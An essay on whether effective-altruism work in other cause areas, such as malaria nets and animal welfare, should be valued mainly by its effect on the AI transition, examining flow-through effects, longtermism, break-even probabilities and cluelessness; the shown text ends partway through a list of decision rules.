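# Judging work in other cause areas by its effect on the AI transition

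## What it means to value other work by its effect on AI

Some people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years argue that donors and governments should judge almost any work, from malaria prevention to forecasting, mainly by whether it helps that transformation go well. The argument comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *How does Animal Welfare/Global Health affect AI Safety?*, a note by Callum Hinchcliffe on the movement's online forum, makes the argument in about two hundred words.

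Hinchcliffe starts from the premise that someone might build very powerful AI in the next few years, and that this could affect most of the value of the future. If so, Hinchcliffe infers, most of the value of any project comes from its effect on whether AI goes well, even if that effect is slight and indirect. Hinchcliffe also thinks a good outcome depends on whether states can coordinate, and scores two fields on that basis. Animal campaigns might lead people to care about more kinds of beings, and might help countries reach climate targets, which could make cooperation easier. But they also raise food prices and put pressure on governments in rich countries. Global health work takes pressure off governments in poorer countries and gives them a little more room for peaceful agreements, though it may also increase the number of people who can make chips or build more capable AI. Hinchcliffe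 leans slightly towards global health. These scores don't include the direct benefits to hens or to children who survive malaria.

### The terms

A cause area is a field of work aimed at one broad problem, such as global health or biosecurity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a practical reason for grouping work this way in a 2013 phone discussion, which jefftk (2013) transcribed as *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. He said that a person can specialise in a cause. Someone who knows the people and ideas in malaria control can quickly assess the next malaria project, but that knowledge doesn't help them assess a project in open science. It probably doesn't help much in working out how a malaria project affects AI either, which is one reason Hinchcliffe's question is awkward to give to the existing experts.

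Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which people develop it, it spreads, and they settle who controls it and what it is for. So "going well" includes who ends up with power and who gets the gains, as well as avoiding a disaster with a system nobody can control. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that machine-learning software or emulations of human brains could be in power in such a future, and that people who expect it can reasonably reach many different practical positions.

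A theory of change is the stated chain of causes by which a project is meant to reach its goal. The chain for bednets is short. Money buys nets, families sleep under them, mosquitoes infect fewer children, and fewer children die. The direct benefit is the good a project does by its own original aim, which here is the deaths prevented. The AI effect is the change the same nets make to how well the AI transition goes. It depends on a second, much longer chain, which might run through a less burdened health ministry to a government with more attention to spare for diplomacy.

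Both kinds of benefit have to be counterfactual, meaning we count only the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave an extreme case in a comment on GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013). Suppose a rich person will fund a project if you don't, and will waste the money if you do. Then your donation achieves nothing, however good the project is. The test applies to both the first and last steps in the chain leading to an effect on AI. Someone else might have bought the nets, and the governments might have reached their agreement anyway.

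### Three strengths of the claim

Write D for a project's direct benefit and A for its AI effect, in the same units, and suppose for simplicity that its whole value is D + A. People who say that AI effects matter may then mean any of these:

1. AI effects are one benefit or harm among several, so A belongs in the sum.
2. AI effects are the largest part of a project's value, so A is bigger than D (ignoring signs, since A may be negative).
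3. People should choose projects by their AI effects alone, ranking them by A and leaving D out.

Almost anyone who counts indirect effects will accept the first claim. Hinchcliffe infers the second, then scores the two fields as if the third were true, but the third doesn't follow from the second. Suppose two malaria programmes each have an AI effect of 100, and one has a direct benefit of 10 and the other of 20. AI effects make up more than four-fifths of the value of both, but because those effects are equal, the only reason to prefer one programme is still the number of deaths it prevents. For the third claim to hold, AI effects would have to vary between projects by more than direct benefits do, and someone would have to be able to tell which projects have the better ones.

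Philosophers have found a similar gap in longtermism, roughly the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney contrast a minimal form with an expansive one. On the expansive form, there are many ways to improve the far future, and effects on it determine the value of our options in nearly every choice, even after the world has invested heavily in longtermist priorities. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only the minimal form, but they leave open which form is more plausible. Likewise, a good argument that some direct AI work, such as alignment research or AI policy, is the best use of the next dollar doesn't show that AI effects should decide between two ways of handing out bed nets.

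### Three other claims about AI and the same bednets

Three further claims are often confused with this one, and a single grant can illustrate the differences. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced its largest grant ever. Together with GiveWell, it gave $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria is a leading cause of death among young children. On Hinchcliffe's view, most of the grant's value comes from how a healthier Congolese population and a less strained Congolese state would affect the AI transition. On the strongest version, the funders should have considered only that effect.

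A different argument is that AI will make the nets pointless, because it may soon design a vaccine that ends malaria or bring a catastrophe that kills the children whom the nets saved. If correct, this argument lowers D, the direct benefit, but doesn't change the AI effect. Hinchcliffe's claim is that something else outweighs the direct benefit, even at the size GiveWell estimates. The pointlessness argument is also rather weak for this grant, because nets last about three years, and a vaccine that arrives in year five would not reduce the benefit of nets that wore out in year three. It has more force against projects with a long lead time (the time between paying for a project and its having the effect claimed for it).

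A second claim is that AI changes how cost-effective other work is. The measure is still deaths prevented per dollar, so someone who cares only about malaria could accept this claim. If AI-driven growth raised Congolese incomes enough for families to buy their own nets, the grant would prevent fewer deaths than planned. If AI upheaval emptied the health budget, it might prevent more. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that every cause area should build transformative AI into its theory of change, and that health and animal projects that aren't robust to such a future are unlikely to be the best use of resources. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals on global health, which Mousa introduced, is another example of this approach.

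The third claim is that AI tools can help do the work. The foundation could use a language model to check household registers or plan delivery routes, which would get nets to more beds. In the discussion under the January 2025 post, one commenter cited two evaluations of AI tutoring in African countries that had found very large effects, and asked whether effective altruists should now be keener on education. Another replied that this might mix two senses of "AI", and used an analogy from the book *AI Snake Oil*, in which people whose only word for transport is "vehicle" hear news about rockets and go to their car dealers. A third commenter distinguished how to use AI for development from which development work to prioritize in light of AI, and thought that plenty of people outside the movement were already working on the first question. Funders make a similar distinction. Arizona State University's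 *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice about the same Coefficient Giving call, warns applicants that the call is not for developing new AI tools.

The four positions are easy to mix up because "AI changes everything, so health charities must take it into account" is a fair summary of them all. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, comes close to that wording. MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, thinks it is confusing to treat AI as one more cause area. He prefers to see it as a set of predictions about the world with implications for most things a person might care about. But his example from global development is how to structure the transition so that the world's poor benefit as much as feasible. That example concerns AI's effect on the poor, while Hinchcliffe's argument concerns the effect in the other direction. MacAskill wants more people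 to work on neglected questions about life after human-level AI, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, while work on global health and animal welfare continues.

### Flow-through effects and broad work

The general idea is older than the worry about AI timelines. In May 2013 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that much of the good a donor does may be indirect. People kept healthy by bednets can contribute more to society, which helps others do the same, and he found it conceivable that these "flow-through effects" swamp the first-order ones. He concluded that a donor who cared only about women's education might conceivably do best by paying for bednets. This conclusion has the same form as Hinchcliffe's question.

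Beckstead agreed that flow-through effects matter a great deal, but thought that work aimed at a problem usually does more for that problem than work aimed elsewhere. Someone worried about publication bias in science would do better to fund a random handful of proposals from people who study it than to fund bed nets. He found indirect approaches more believable for broader goals, and plausible for one as broad as making the future go better. How broad a goal "the AI transition goes well" is depends on what it includes. Solving a technical problem in alignment looks like a narrow goal, similar to reducing publication bias, while having competent and peaceful governments in place when the technology arrives looks a good deal broader.

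Donors had been multiplying together a problem's size, its tractability and its room for more funding. Beckstead proposed including a fourth factor, a "flow-through ratio" of indirect to direct good. If the ratio is about the same for every cause, the ranking of causes doesn't change. Toby Ord, another philosopher, added in the same thread that showing indirect effects to be good is far from showing them to be large.

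Karnofsky answered Beckstead with a worked example. In it, we have a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, X is worth 100 expected lives and Y is worth 1,000. He then assumed that each person saved has a 1% chance of working on the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as ours. If we solve X, about ten of the 1,000 people saved go to work on Y. Together they have roughly a 1% chance of solving it, which is worth another 10,000 lives. Karnofsky concluded that, with this effect included, X beats Y by about a factor of ten.

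He had left out a term. Those 10,000 lives depend on our solving X, and the chance of that is 10%. With that term included, X is worth about 1,100 lives and Y still about 1,000. The corrected example illustrates the second strength of the claim without the third, because more than nine-tenths of X's value is indirect, yet a donor has hardly any reason to prefer one to the other.

Beckstead objected that the example has only two problems, one of which dwarfs the other. He thought that in a world with many problems, indirect effects are roughly proportional to direct ones. A few days later he allowed that the example might apply where success is more or less all-or-nothing and extremely world-changing, and Karnofsky agreed that it applied only in those cases. People who now value other work by its effect on AI are in effect betting that the AI transition is such a case.

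In his doctoral thesis on the same subject, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead separates three kinds of benefit from a good deed such as curing a child's blindness. Proximate benefits are the fairly short-run and predictable ones that people normally have in mind. The deed may also speed up development, moving the world a little faster along its existing path. Finally, it may change that path, which he calls a trajectory change. He then sorts attempts to shape the far future along a spectrum from targeted to broad. Targeted attempts, like stopping an asteroid, aim at a specific effect, while broad ones, like better education for talented children, rely on unforeseeable ripple effects. Because he believed that reducing suffering on factory farms has very little ripple effect, Beckstead came to think it much less important, compared with other things,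 than he had before.

The EA Forum reference page *Broad vs. narrow interventions* splits this distinction into two questions: how many causal steps lie between the work and its result, and how many separate causal paths lead there. By these measures, Hinchcliffe's reasoning is an odd hybrid of broad and narrow. Bednets are broad work in Beckstead's sense, and broad work appeals partly because its benefits can arrive by many routes, so it doesn't much matter if one of them fails. Valuing nets by their effect on AI keeps the long chain of steps but ignores every route that doesn't pass through AI.

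AI came up early in this discussion, when a commenter on Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) argued that if machine superintelligence is largely inevitable, we can affect the far future almost only by affecting how it is developed. The commenter had met someone who thought that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation would do more for that development than direct AI work would, a view the commenter found implausible.

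For most of the following decade this was a speculative side topic. It became central in 2025, when 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers organisation, announced in March that it would focus more on human-level AI, and MacAskill made his proposal in October. Funding for AI work also grew. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder's president wrote in 2026 that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready for it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and has been giving substantially more since. But in 2026 it also raised that year's allocation to the charities GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, which suggests that it doesn't choose projects by their AI effects alone.

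## The argument that AI outcomes dominate the value of other work

Hinchcliffe gets from "powerful AI may come soon and could affect most of the future's value" to "most of any project's value is its effect on AI" in a single step. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Transformative AI is coming soon.
2. Most of the future's value depends on how the AI transition goes.
3. Work in other cause areas changes how the transition goes, in a direction we can foresee.
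4. For a typical project, that change is worth more than the project's direct benefit.

We can call these the timing, bottleneck, influence and weight premises. The weight premise is very nearly the conclusion, since anyone who accepts it already accepts that a project's effect on AI is the largest part of its value. The other three support the weight premise but don't prove it, because all three could be true of a project whose effect on AI is foreseeable but tiny.

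Even if most of the future's value depends on AI, it doesn't follow that most of a particular project's value does. Most of a country's prosperity may depend on its central bank, but hardly any of the value of a plumber's visit comes from its effect on interest rates. The argument needs the influence and weight premises to connect the future's value to the project's.

The timing premise matters mainly because the foreseeable influence of present work fades over time. If transformative AI were two hundred years off, the transition might still determine most of the future's value, but nobody could predict how a bednet bought today would affect it. The argument doesn't require certainty that AI will come soon. Forecasts vary a lot, but suppose there is only a 50% chance that it does, and that bednets have no foreseeable effect on a late transition. An expected AI effect that would have been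 a thousand times the direct benefit is then still five hundred times as large, so doubts about timing alone rarely change the conclusion.

### A rival argument from the same bottleneck

In 2025 a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare causes, set out a different argument, which it had been hearing from people at effective altruism conferences and from potential funders. They thought the coming of AI made work in other areas useless, or nearly so. The team reconstructed their reasoning roughly like this:

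1. The value of the future flows through the AI revolution, and other cause areas have no significant independent effect on it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the AI revolution go well.
3. The only effective way to do that is direct AI work.

The argument's conclusion is that direct AI work is the only effective thing to do. The team set out the argument to criticise it, and admitted that this wording is too strong, since someone can think AI work is the most important without thinking everything else is useless. The wording is also vague about what "effective" means.

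Both arguments start from the bottleneck premise, but they differ on whether anything other than direct AI work affects the transition. If health or animal work affects it appreciably, the last step of the rival argument is false. If not, the influence premise is false, and a bednet has roughly no effect on the transition. So two donors who agree completely about the importance of AI can reach opposite conclusions about the Congo grant, with one no longer buying nets and the other still buying them for the sake of diplomacy.

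Rethink Priorities partly agreed with the second donor on this point. Its researchers suggested that disease surveillance and the habits of cooperation built up around it could be useful in an AI crisis. More speculatively, they suggested that easing climate and resource pressures could make countries more cooperative. They didn't claim that these were the best ways to help the transition, which was sensible given Gregory Lewis's objection that we should be suspicious when work someone already favoured also turns out to be best for a new goal.

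Some of the disagreement is about what counts as direct AI work. The researchers pointed out that if the term covers animal advocacy aimed at the values of AI systems, the rival argument is no longer a reason to take money out of animal welfare. MacAskill partly adopts this broader definition, with a list that runs from AI persuasion to space governance. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025) defends a different kind of work on the same basis. Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, thinks the team there should keep teaching the ideas of effective altruism as part of the organisation's work on AI. The link to AI is short in that case, since some readers of a careers site go on to work on AI, so it gives little support to claims that work such as distributing mosquito nets affects the AI transition through a longer series of steps.

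The rival argument also relies on the assumption that direct AI work succeeds. Rethink Priorities' researchers thought this was too optimistic. If the AI revolution is unpredictable enough to ruin everyone's plans for health care, it may ruin plans for AI too. People worried about AI have also founded and funded companies that sped up its development. I think the researchers are right, but their objection is also a problem for Hinchcliffe's position.

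 An unpredictable transition is harder to steer from a distance than from close by, and the bednet is a long way off.

### One event or many

The bottleneck premise is most tempting to someone who pictures the transition as a single event that ends in either extinction or utopia, since either would make the nets pointless. Rethink Priorities' researchers thought it more accurate to describe the transition as many events spread over time and place, with effects that depend on local conditions, unless a self-improving system changes everything at once. They also doubted that intelligence alone would remove the legal, cultural and supply-chain obstacles that hold up existing solutions. For example, HIV treatments are extremely effective, but people still die when governments stop paying for them.

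*The future will be weirder than that*, a forum post about plans for animal advocacy, makes the opposite case. It argues that even if AI never got smarter than a person at the 99th percentile, unemployment would be close to 100% and the present political and economic order would probably disappear. The post is responding to people who expect today's campaigners and their contacts among policymakers to remain useful after these changes. If it's right, the bottleneck premise is stronger, but the influence premise is weaker for any project whose effect on AI depends on such contacts lasting through the upheaval.

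The argument assumes both that much of the future's value depends on the AI transition and that other work can affect that transition. Each premise is plausible on some timetable, but it's harder to find one on which both are strong. A short, sharp transition strengthens the first premise but leaves other work little time to have an effect. A two-year-old saved by a bed net this year will play no part in a transition that is over in five years, so the net can affect it only through parents, clinics and budgets. Over twenty-five years that child could become a voter, an engineer or a diplomat, but many other things would also shape the future in that time, and less of its value would depend on AI.

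Work can also have effects that last through a transition without changing the transition itself. People campaigned against slavery before factories had spread far, and their gains outlasted industrialisation even though they weren't trying to influence it. Gains from other work could likewise last through the AI transition, unless technology that permanently locks in values or institutions arrives soon afterwards.

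Rethink Priorities gives nuclear weapons as an example of a bottleneck that people overestimated. In "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and Rethink Priorities to 1951, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the century ended, unless something "quite unforeseeable" intervened: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after most people had died, or a single government would unify the world and hold all the major weapons. None of the three happened. Rethink Priorities adds that conventional arms, traditional statecraft and international accords all stayed important after the bomb was developed.

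George Orwell had already considered the outcome Russell left out. In *Future of Socialism* (1947), he wrote that fear of atomic weapons might stop everyone from using them. He thought this the worst possibility of all, because it would divide the world among two or three unconquerable superstates with slaves at the bottom. He was right that deterrence might hold, but most of what he expected to come with it didn't happen.

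Russell did have reason to worry, though. One explanation UnHerd offers for the failed prediction is that it nearly came true. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, realised that it was a false alarm. Russell took a similar view of the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Last Essay*, a 1967 manuscript, he wrote that Khrushchev's nerve had failed at the last possible moment and asked whether we could count on that always happening. If the chance of a nuclear war before 2000 was, say, one in three, then Russell's list was wrong, but preventing that war might still have been the most valuable thing anyone could do.

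So the Russell case is good evidence against the "utopia or extinction" version of the bottleneck premise, but fairly weak evidence against the version in which a great deal depends on AI. It also illustrates a problem for the influence premise, because whoever taught Petrov to think critically about a computer's output may have done an enormous amount of good, but nobody funding those lessons could have foreseen it.

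### Lives saved before AI arrives

Some of the value of other work does not depend on AI outcomes. A child saved by a bed net this year gets to live this year and the next, whatever happens afterwards.

Years after the transition still count toward the direct benefit of saving a life, discounted by the risk that AI kills everyone. If a child would otherwise live another 60 years, transformative AI arrives in five, and there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone on arrival, the child can expect five years plus 90% of 55, or 54.5. The risk reduces the direct benefit by about 9%. (Toby Ord once put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over a century.) A 90% risk would leave only 10.5 years, but at anything like Ord's figure the direct benefit is nearly intact. The weight premise therefore has to rest on the AI effect being large, not on the direct benefit being small.

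Even a large effect on the AI transition wouldn't decide what some donors should fund. A risk-averse donor may prefer a predictable gain now to a slightly better chance of a vast benefit. Another may hold that a benefit to later people doesn't compensate a child for dying of malaria, and that the two therefore shouldn't be added together.

### Giving future people less weight

With short timelines, the bottleneck premise depends less on longtermism than is often assumed. Pure time discounting means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, quotes an example from Greaves and MacAskill's paper in which population and average wellbeing stay constant for ever and we discount future wellbeing by 1% a year. They say that all the wellbeing from year 100 onwards then comes to only about a third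 of the wellbeing in the first hundred years, and conclude that their argument fails at such a discount rate. (The correct figure is closer to three-fifths. A third is roughly the later wellbeing's share of the total.) MichaelA disagrees, because wellbeing might grow by more than 1% a year for, say, ten thousand years, and the far future could then still hold most of the value.

If AI is close, the bottleneck premise holds without that reply. At the same 1% rate, about 95% of all discounted wellbeing still comes after a transition five years away. But discounting greatly reduces the total value at stake. The whole infinite future is worth only a hundred years of wellbeing at today's level, instead of the billions or trillions of lives that longtermists usually consider. A tiny change in the odds of a good transition is therefore worth much less, which weakens the weight premise but not the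 bottleneck premise.

Much the same is true of person-affecting views, on which bringing new people into existence is neither good nor bad in itself. On many such views, human extinction is bad mainly for the people alive at the time. If the transition comes within a few years, those are the about eight billion people alive today. That is enough people for AI to matter a great deal, but far fewer than the astronomical numbers who could live in the future.

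Longtermists who accept a person-affecting view can still try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, but MichaelA thought Greaves and MacAskill relied on this too confidently. In their toy model, influencing a future world government was about 30 times as valuable as giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, and MichaelA noted that this doesn't leave much margin for error. It leaves hardly any for an indirect effect, because a chain of five steps, each with an even chance of holding, would cancel a thirtyfold advantage.

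### When long-run effects swamp short-run ones

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, asks how often, if we give future people full weight, long-run effects are big enough to decide what we should do. The paper's cases are asteroids and childhood blindness rather than AI, but giving future people full weight raises the same question about AI.

Thorstad calls an option "swamping" if its expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect of any option available. If L is long-term value and S is short-term value, the condition for option o is:

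E[L(o)] > the largest |E[S(o′)]| among all the options o′

Thorstad's test is stricter than the weight premise, which compares a project's AI effect only with the same project's direct benefit. Nets pass Thorstad's test only if their long-run effect is bigger than both their own direct benefit and the short-run effect of the best alternative. Thorstad argues against the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is a swamping one whose long-term effects are also close to the best available.

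Thorstad thinks this was probably true once, when the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey in the 1990s. The survey mapped about 95% of the near-earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, for $70 million. Asteroids that large hit the earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction, and takes 10 trillion as a low estimate of the number of future lives. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, while the best short-term charities spend several thousand dollars to save a life.

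The $7 figure is wrong on those inputs. Thorstad describes multiplying by the chance that an asteroid hits in the next century, but the calculation gives $7 only if that step is left out. Including the one-in-6,000 chance raises the cost to $42,000 per life, which makes bednets cheaper than the survey. The survey is cheaper again, at $420 per life, if the future holds a quadrillion lives, and published estimates go far higher than that. The example therefore fails on Thorstad's most cautious assumptions but holds on larger estimates, and it depends more on how many future lives one expects than he suggests.

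Thorstad then gives three reasons why most decisions aren't like that one. First, the probability of a large long-run effect often falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If a project's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an effect above fifty lives is less than one in a million, and astronomical effects add almost nothing to the average. Thorstad's evidence is that surprisingly few shocks have lasting effects. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

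People who expect AI soon can reasonably reply that the effect of a health programme doesn't have to last for centuries by itself, because the transition might make it permanent if it lasts until then. Hiroshima, for example, took about a decade to recover from the atomic bomb, so a transition in 1950 would have come while the city was still badly depleted.

They have a weaker reply to Thorstad's second reason, that good and bad effects tend to cancel out. He writes that by driving down the road, you might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent. When we have little evidence, we should give similar odds to effects in either direction, so the expected total shrinks towards zero. Hinchcliffe's own assessment of global health includes effects in both directions, since the work could make room for peaceful agreements but could also leave more people able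 to build chips. Short timelines help a bit, because predicting five years ahead is easier than predicting five hundred. But we'd still have to know whether a stronger Congolese state makes the transition better, and philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that we can even put odds on such things.

Thorstad's last reason is that donors can't identify the rare options that would change history. There may be seventeen children whose sight, if saved on just the right days, would put history on a better course, but a donor with $5,000 can't find them. That donor is choosing between half a dozen well-known charities, and for most of the children these charities treat, the main benefit is being able to see. Likewise, there may be a district where nets would free up exactly the official whose attention an AI treaty needs, but nobody knows which district that is.

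By Thorstad's reasoning, the best candidates for swamping are projects that, like the asteroid survey, address a known danger and can reduce it in a few steps. Some direct AI work may fit that description, but bednets don't. This gives even someone who fully accepts the bottleneck premise a reason to doubt the weight premise for most work in other areas.

### Useless or merely outweighed

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' piece complained that it had answered the wrong argument. The commenter said most people who prioritise AI think it is so important that work on it is almost always worth more than other work, not that it makes other work useless. On this view, a malaria programme could keep all its value and still be worth less than work on AI.

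Hayley Clatterbuck replied for the team that they had wanted a manageable question, and she doubted that other work is always outweighed. How other donors spend their money and what a person is good at also matter to the choice. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and thought that an idea that looked great before accounting for AI generally wouldn't look much better afterwards.

Clatterbuck answered with cases where it might. At present, making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons is a good intervention but not a great one, because the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is not knowing how to make the weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle, and controls on them become much more valuable. Similarly, if AI would make factory farming worse through a particular technology, such as a kind of precision farming, a campaign to ban that technology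 would look much better.

These cases refute the idea that accounting for AI can only lower the value of other work. They don't show that the work is more valuable than direct AI work, and that comparison was the commenter's main point. They also depend on a specific mechanism, and nobody has proposed a comparable one for most health programmes.

Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that AI cuts the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90%. Clatterbuck agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce a project's value, but didn't want to replace one blanket rule with a milder one, since AI can also raise a project's stakes.

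The commenter weighs a malaria programme against direct AI work, while the weight premise weighs two parts of the malaria programme's own value against each other. But anyone who accepts the weight premise has a reason to make the commenter's comparison too. If nets are valuable mainly for their effect on the AI transition, a donor has to compare them with projects designed to influence it, and one who took Hinchcliffe's argument seriously might well buy fewer nets.

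## How large and how certain an indirect effect must be

Nobody has measured the effect of a bednet on the AI transition. We can still work out how big it would have to be to matter, and then ask whether an effect of that size is believable. Write a project's value as

V = D + Δp × S

V is the project's whole value and D is its direct benefit, as before. Δp is the change the project makes to the probability of a good transition, so it is negative if the project makes a good transition less likely. S, the value at stake, is how much better a good transition would be than a bad one. D and S have to be in the same units, here lives. The product Δp × S is the AI effect.

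The formula allows only two outcomes, good and bad, so it would need another term to cover a project that made a good transition slightly better, say by spreading its gains to poorer countries. In this simple version, S is the same for every project and only Δp differs. Two donors who disagree about S by a factor of a thousand should therefore still rank projects' AI effects in the same order.

### Breaking even

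Suppose $1 million buys nets at an illustrative $5,000 per life saved, so that D is 200 lives. For S, take a modest figure. A bad transition kills all 8.2 billion people now alive, a good one kills nobody, and people who don't yet exist count for nothing. The AI effect then equals the direct benefit when

Δp = 200 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 2.4 in 100 million

If the nets cut the risk of extinction by more than that, most of their value comes from AI.

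People find the weight premise attractive because 2.4 in 100 million sounds like almost nothing, but that is the effect of only $1 million. At the same rate, the $276 million Congo grant would have to cut the risk by about one in 150,000, and $100 billion of similar work would have to cut it by a quarter of a percentage point. Those figures aren't absurd, but nobody has produced evidence for them.

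The break-even point depends much more on whether we count future people than on the details of the malaria programme. It rises to 3.7 in 100 million if we count years of life rather than lives, and assume that a saved child gains 60 years while the average person alive has 40 left. If we include future people and use 10 trillion lives, the low estimate in Thorstad's asteroid example, it drops to 2 in 100 billion.

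Some donors will refuse to multiply such a small probability by such a large number. Thorstad mentions views that give small chances of preventing large harms far less weight than their expected value. The crudest such rule ignores any change in probability below one in a million. Oddly, this rule makes the Congo grant's AI effect depend on how many donors split the grant. At the break-even rate, the whole grant changes the risk by nearly seven in a million, so a single donor could count the effect. If 276 donors gave $1 million each instead, none of them could count any of it.

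### When the effect might be harmful

So far the nets have definitely helped. But Hinchcliffe listed ways in which global health work might make the transition worse as well as better. Suppose the project changes the probability of a good transition by an amount m in one direction or the other, and has a chance q of helping. Its expected effect is then

qm − (1 − q)m = (2q − 1)m

If the project is 52% likely to help and 48% likely to do equal harm, the expected benefit is only 4% of m. To break even, the effect must therefore be 25 times as large as if the project were certain to help, or about 6 in 10 million.

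| Chance that the effect helps | How many times larger it must be | Break-even size per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 75% | 2 | 4.9 in 100 million |
| 60% | 5 | 1.2 in 10 million |
| 52% | 25 | 6.1 in 10 million |
| 51% | 50 | 1.2 in a million |

An effect of 6.1 in 10 million saves 5,000 expected lives if it helps and loses 5,000 if it harms. For a programme that fairly reliably saves 200 children, that is a gamble 25 times the size of the direct benefit. With a 52% chance of helping, the gamble adds 200 expected lives, but with a 48% chance it subtracts 200, leaving the whole project with no expected net benefit. I don't know of any method for distinguishing 52% from 48% when estimating the effect of bednets on diplomacy.

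The effect also has to be surprisingly big for an indirect one. If every $1 million of health work had an effect this size, $100 billion would raise or lower the risk of extinction by six percentage points.

The possible harm may also be larger than the possible help. A project with a 60% chance of helping by m and a 40% chance of harming by 2m makes things worse on average, even though it will probably help.

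### Compared with direct AI work

Suppose that $1 million spent on direct AI work cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, a figure as hypothetical as the others. That reduction is worth 8,200 expected lives.

Suppose a malaria programme's expected AI effect, after allowing for doubt about its direction, is 5 in 100 million. That is worth 410 lives, on top of the 200 the programme saves directly, so two-thirds of its value comes from AI, as Hinchcliffe inferred. But the same money spent on direct AI work would do 20 times as much for the AI transition, and more than 13 times as much good in total.

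A project's AI effect makes up most of the project's value once the effect passes 2.4 in 100 million, but it must reach one in a million to match direct AI work. If the nets' effect falls between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 41, the weight premise is true of the nets, but they are still a poor way to help AI go well.

Direct AI work can also backfire, so the discount for uncertain direction should apply to it as well as to nets. If the one-in-a-million effect is 60% likely to be a cut in risk and 40% likely to be an equal increase, it is worth 1,640 lives. If the chance of a cut is only 52%, it is worth 328 lives, less than the malaria programme's total of 610. Direct AI work probably has better odds of reducing risk than nets do, because it has fewer steps that can go wrong and people can sometimes check the early ones, but a donor has to argue for those odds case by case.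 Anyone who divides money among causes, as Rethink Priorities does through its Cross-Cause Fund, needs a way to handle such guesses.

### Cluelessness

The 52% above was made up, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could justify such a number. They call this problem cluelessness, the inability to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. *Cluelessness* (Hilary Greaves, 2016) separates cases where the unknown effects can be ignored in making a decision from cases where they can't.

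Her example of the first kind is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both of you by a few seconds, which slightly delays other people, and before long somebody conceives a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Everything that child does is then partly a result of your helping. Such effects don't fade away, and the actual effects don't cancel out either. If we add up n independent steps, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total's typical distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of n. After 10,000 steps it is about 80 away on average. So we can't be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

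Greaves thinks this doesn't stop us from deciding. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The actual effects won't cancel out, but the two stories do in the expected value, which leaves the foreseeable benefit of getting her across the road.

Greaves's main example of complex cluelessness is the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets. In such cases, we have some reason to think an action's unforeseen effects will tend to be substantially better than the alternative's, some reason to think they will tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Preventing child deaths changes the size of the population, partly because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people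 and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't treat the two conclusions as equally likely just because we haven't settled the question.

Hinchcliffe's considerations fit this pattern. Healthier countries may have more room for peaceful agreements, and they may also produce more chip engineers, but these two considerations are not symmetrical. This makes it harder to accept Thorstad's suggestion that, when evidence is thin, we should give similar odds to good and bad effects, so that the expected effect shrinks towards zero. Greaves's argument supports doing that in the case of the old lady but not in the case of the nets.

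One reply is that we should pick our best estimate anyway and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be right in the end. A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* defends this reply, arguing that however unsure we are, our average estimates will surely differ from one problem to another. That is probably true, but moving from 52% to 48% eliminates the project's whole value, so if the choice of estimate within that range is arbitrary, the decision about the project is arbitrary too.

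Greaves explores an alternative, which is to hold a set of probabilities at once. Suppose a donor can say only that the nets' chance of helping the transition is somewhere between 45% and 55%, and that the effect is worth 5,000 lives either way. The AI effect then lies between −500 and +500, and the project's total value between −300 and +700. Greaves considers three rules for acting on such a range:

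- On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the set. The donor may buy the nets or not.
- A restrictive rule forbids any option that another beats on even one of the probabilities. Buying the nets and not buying them are then both wrong.
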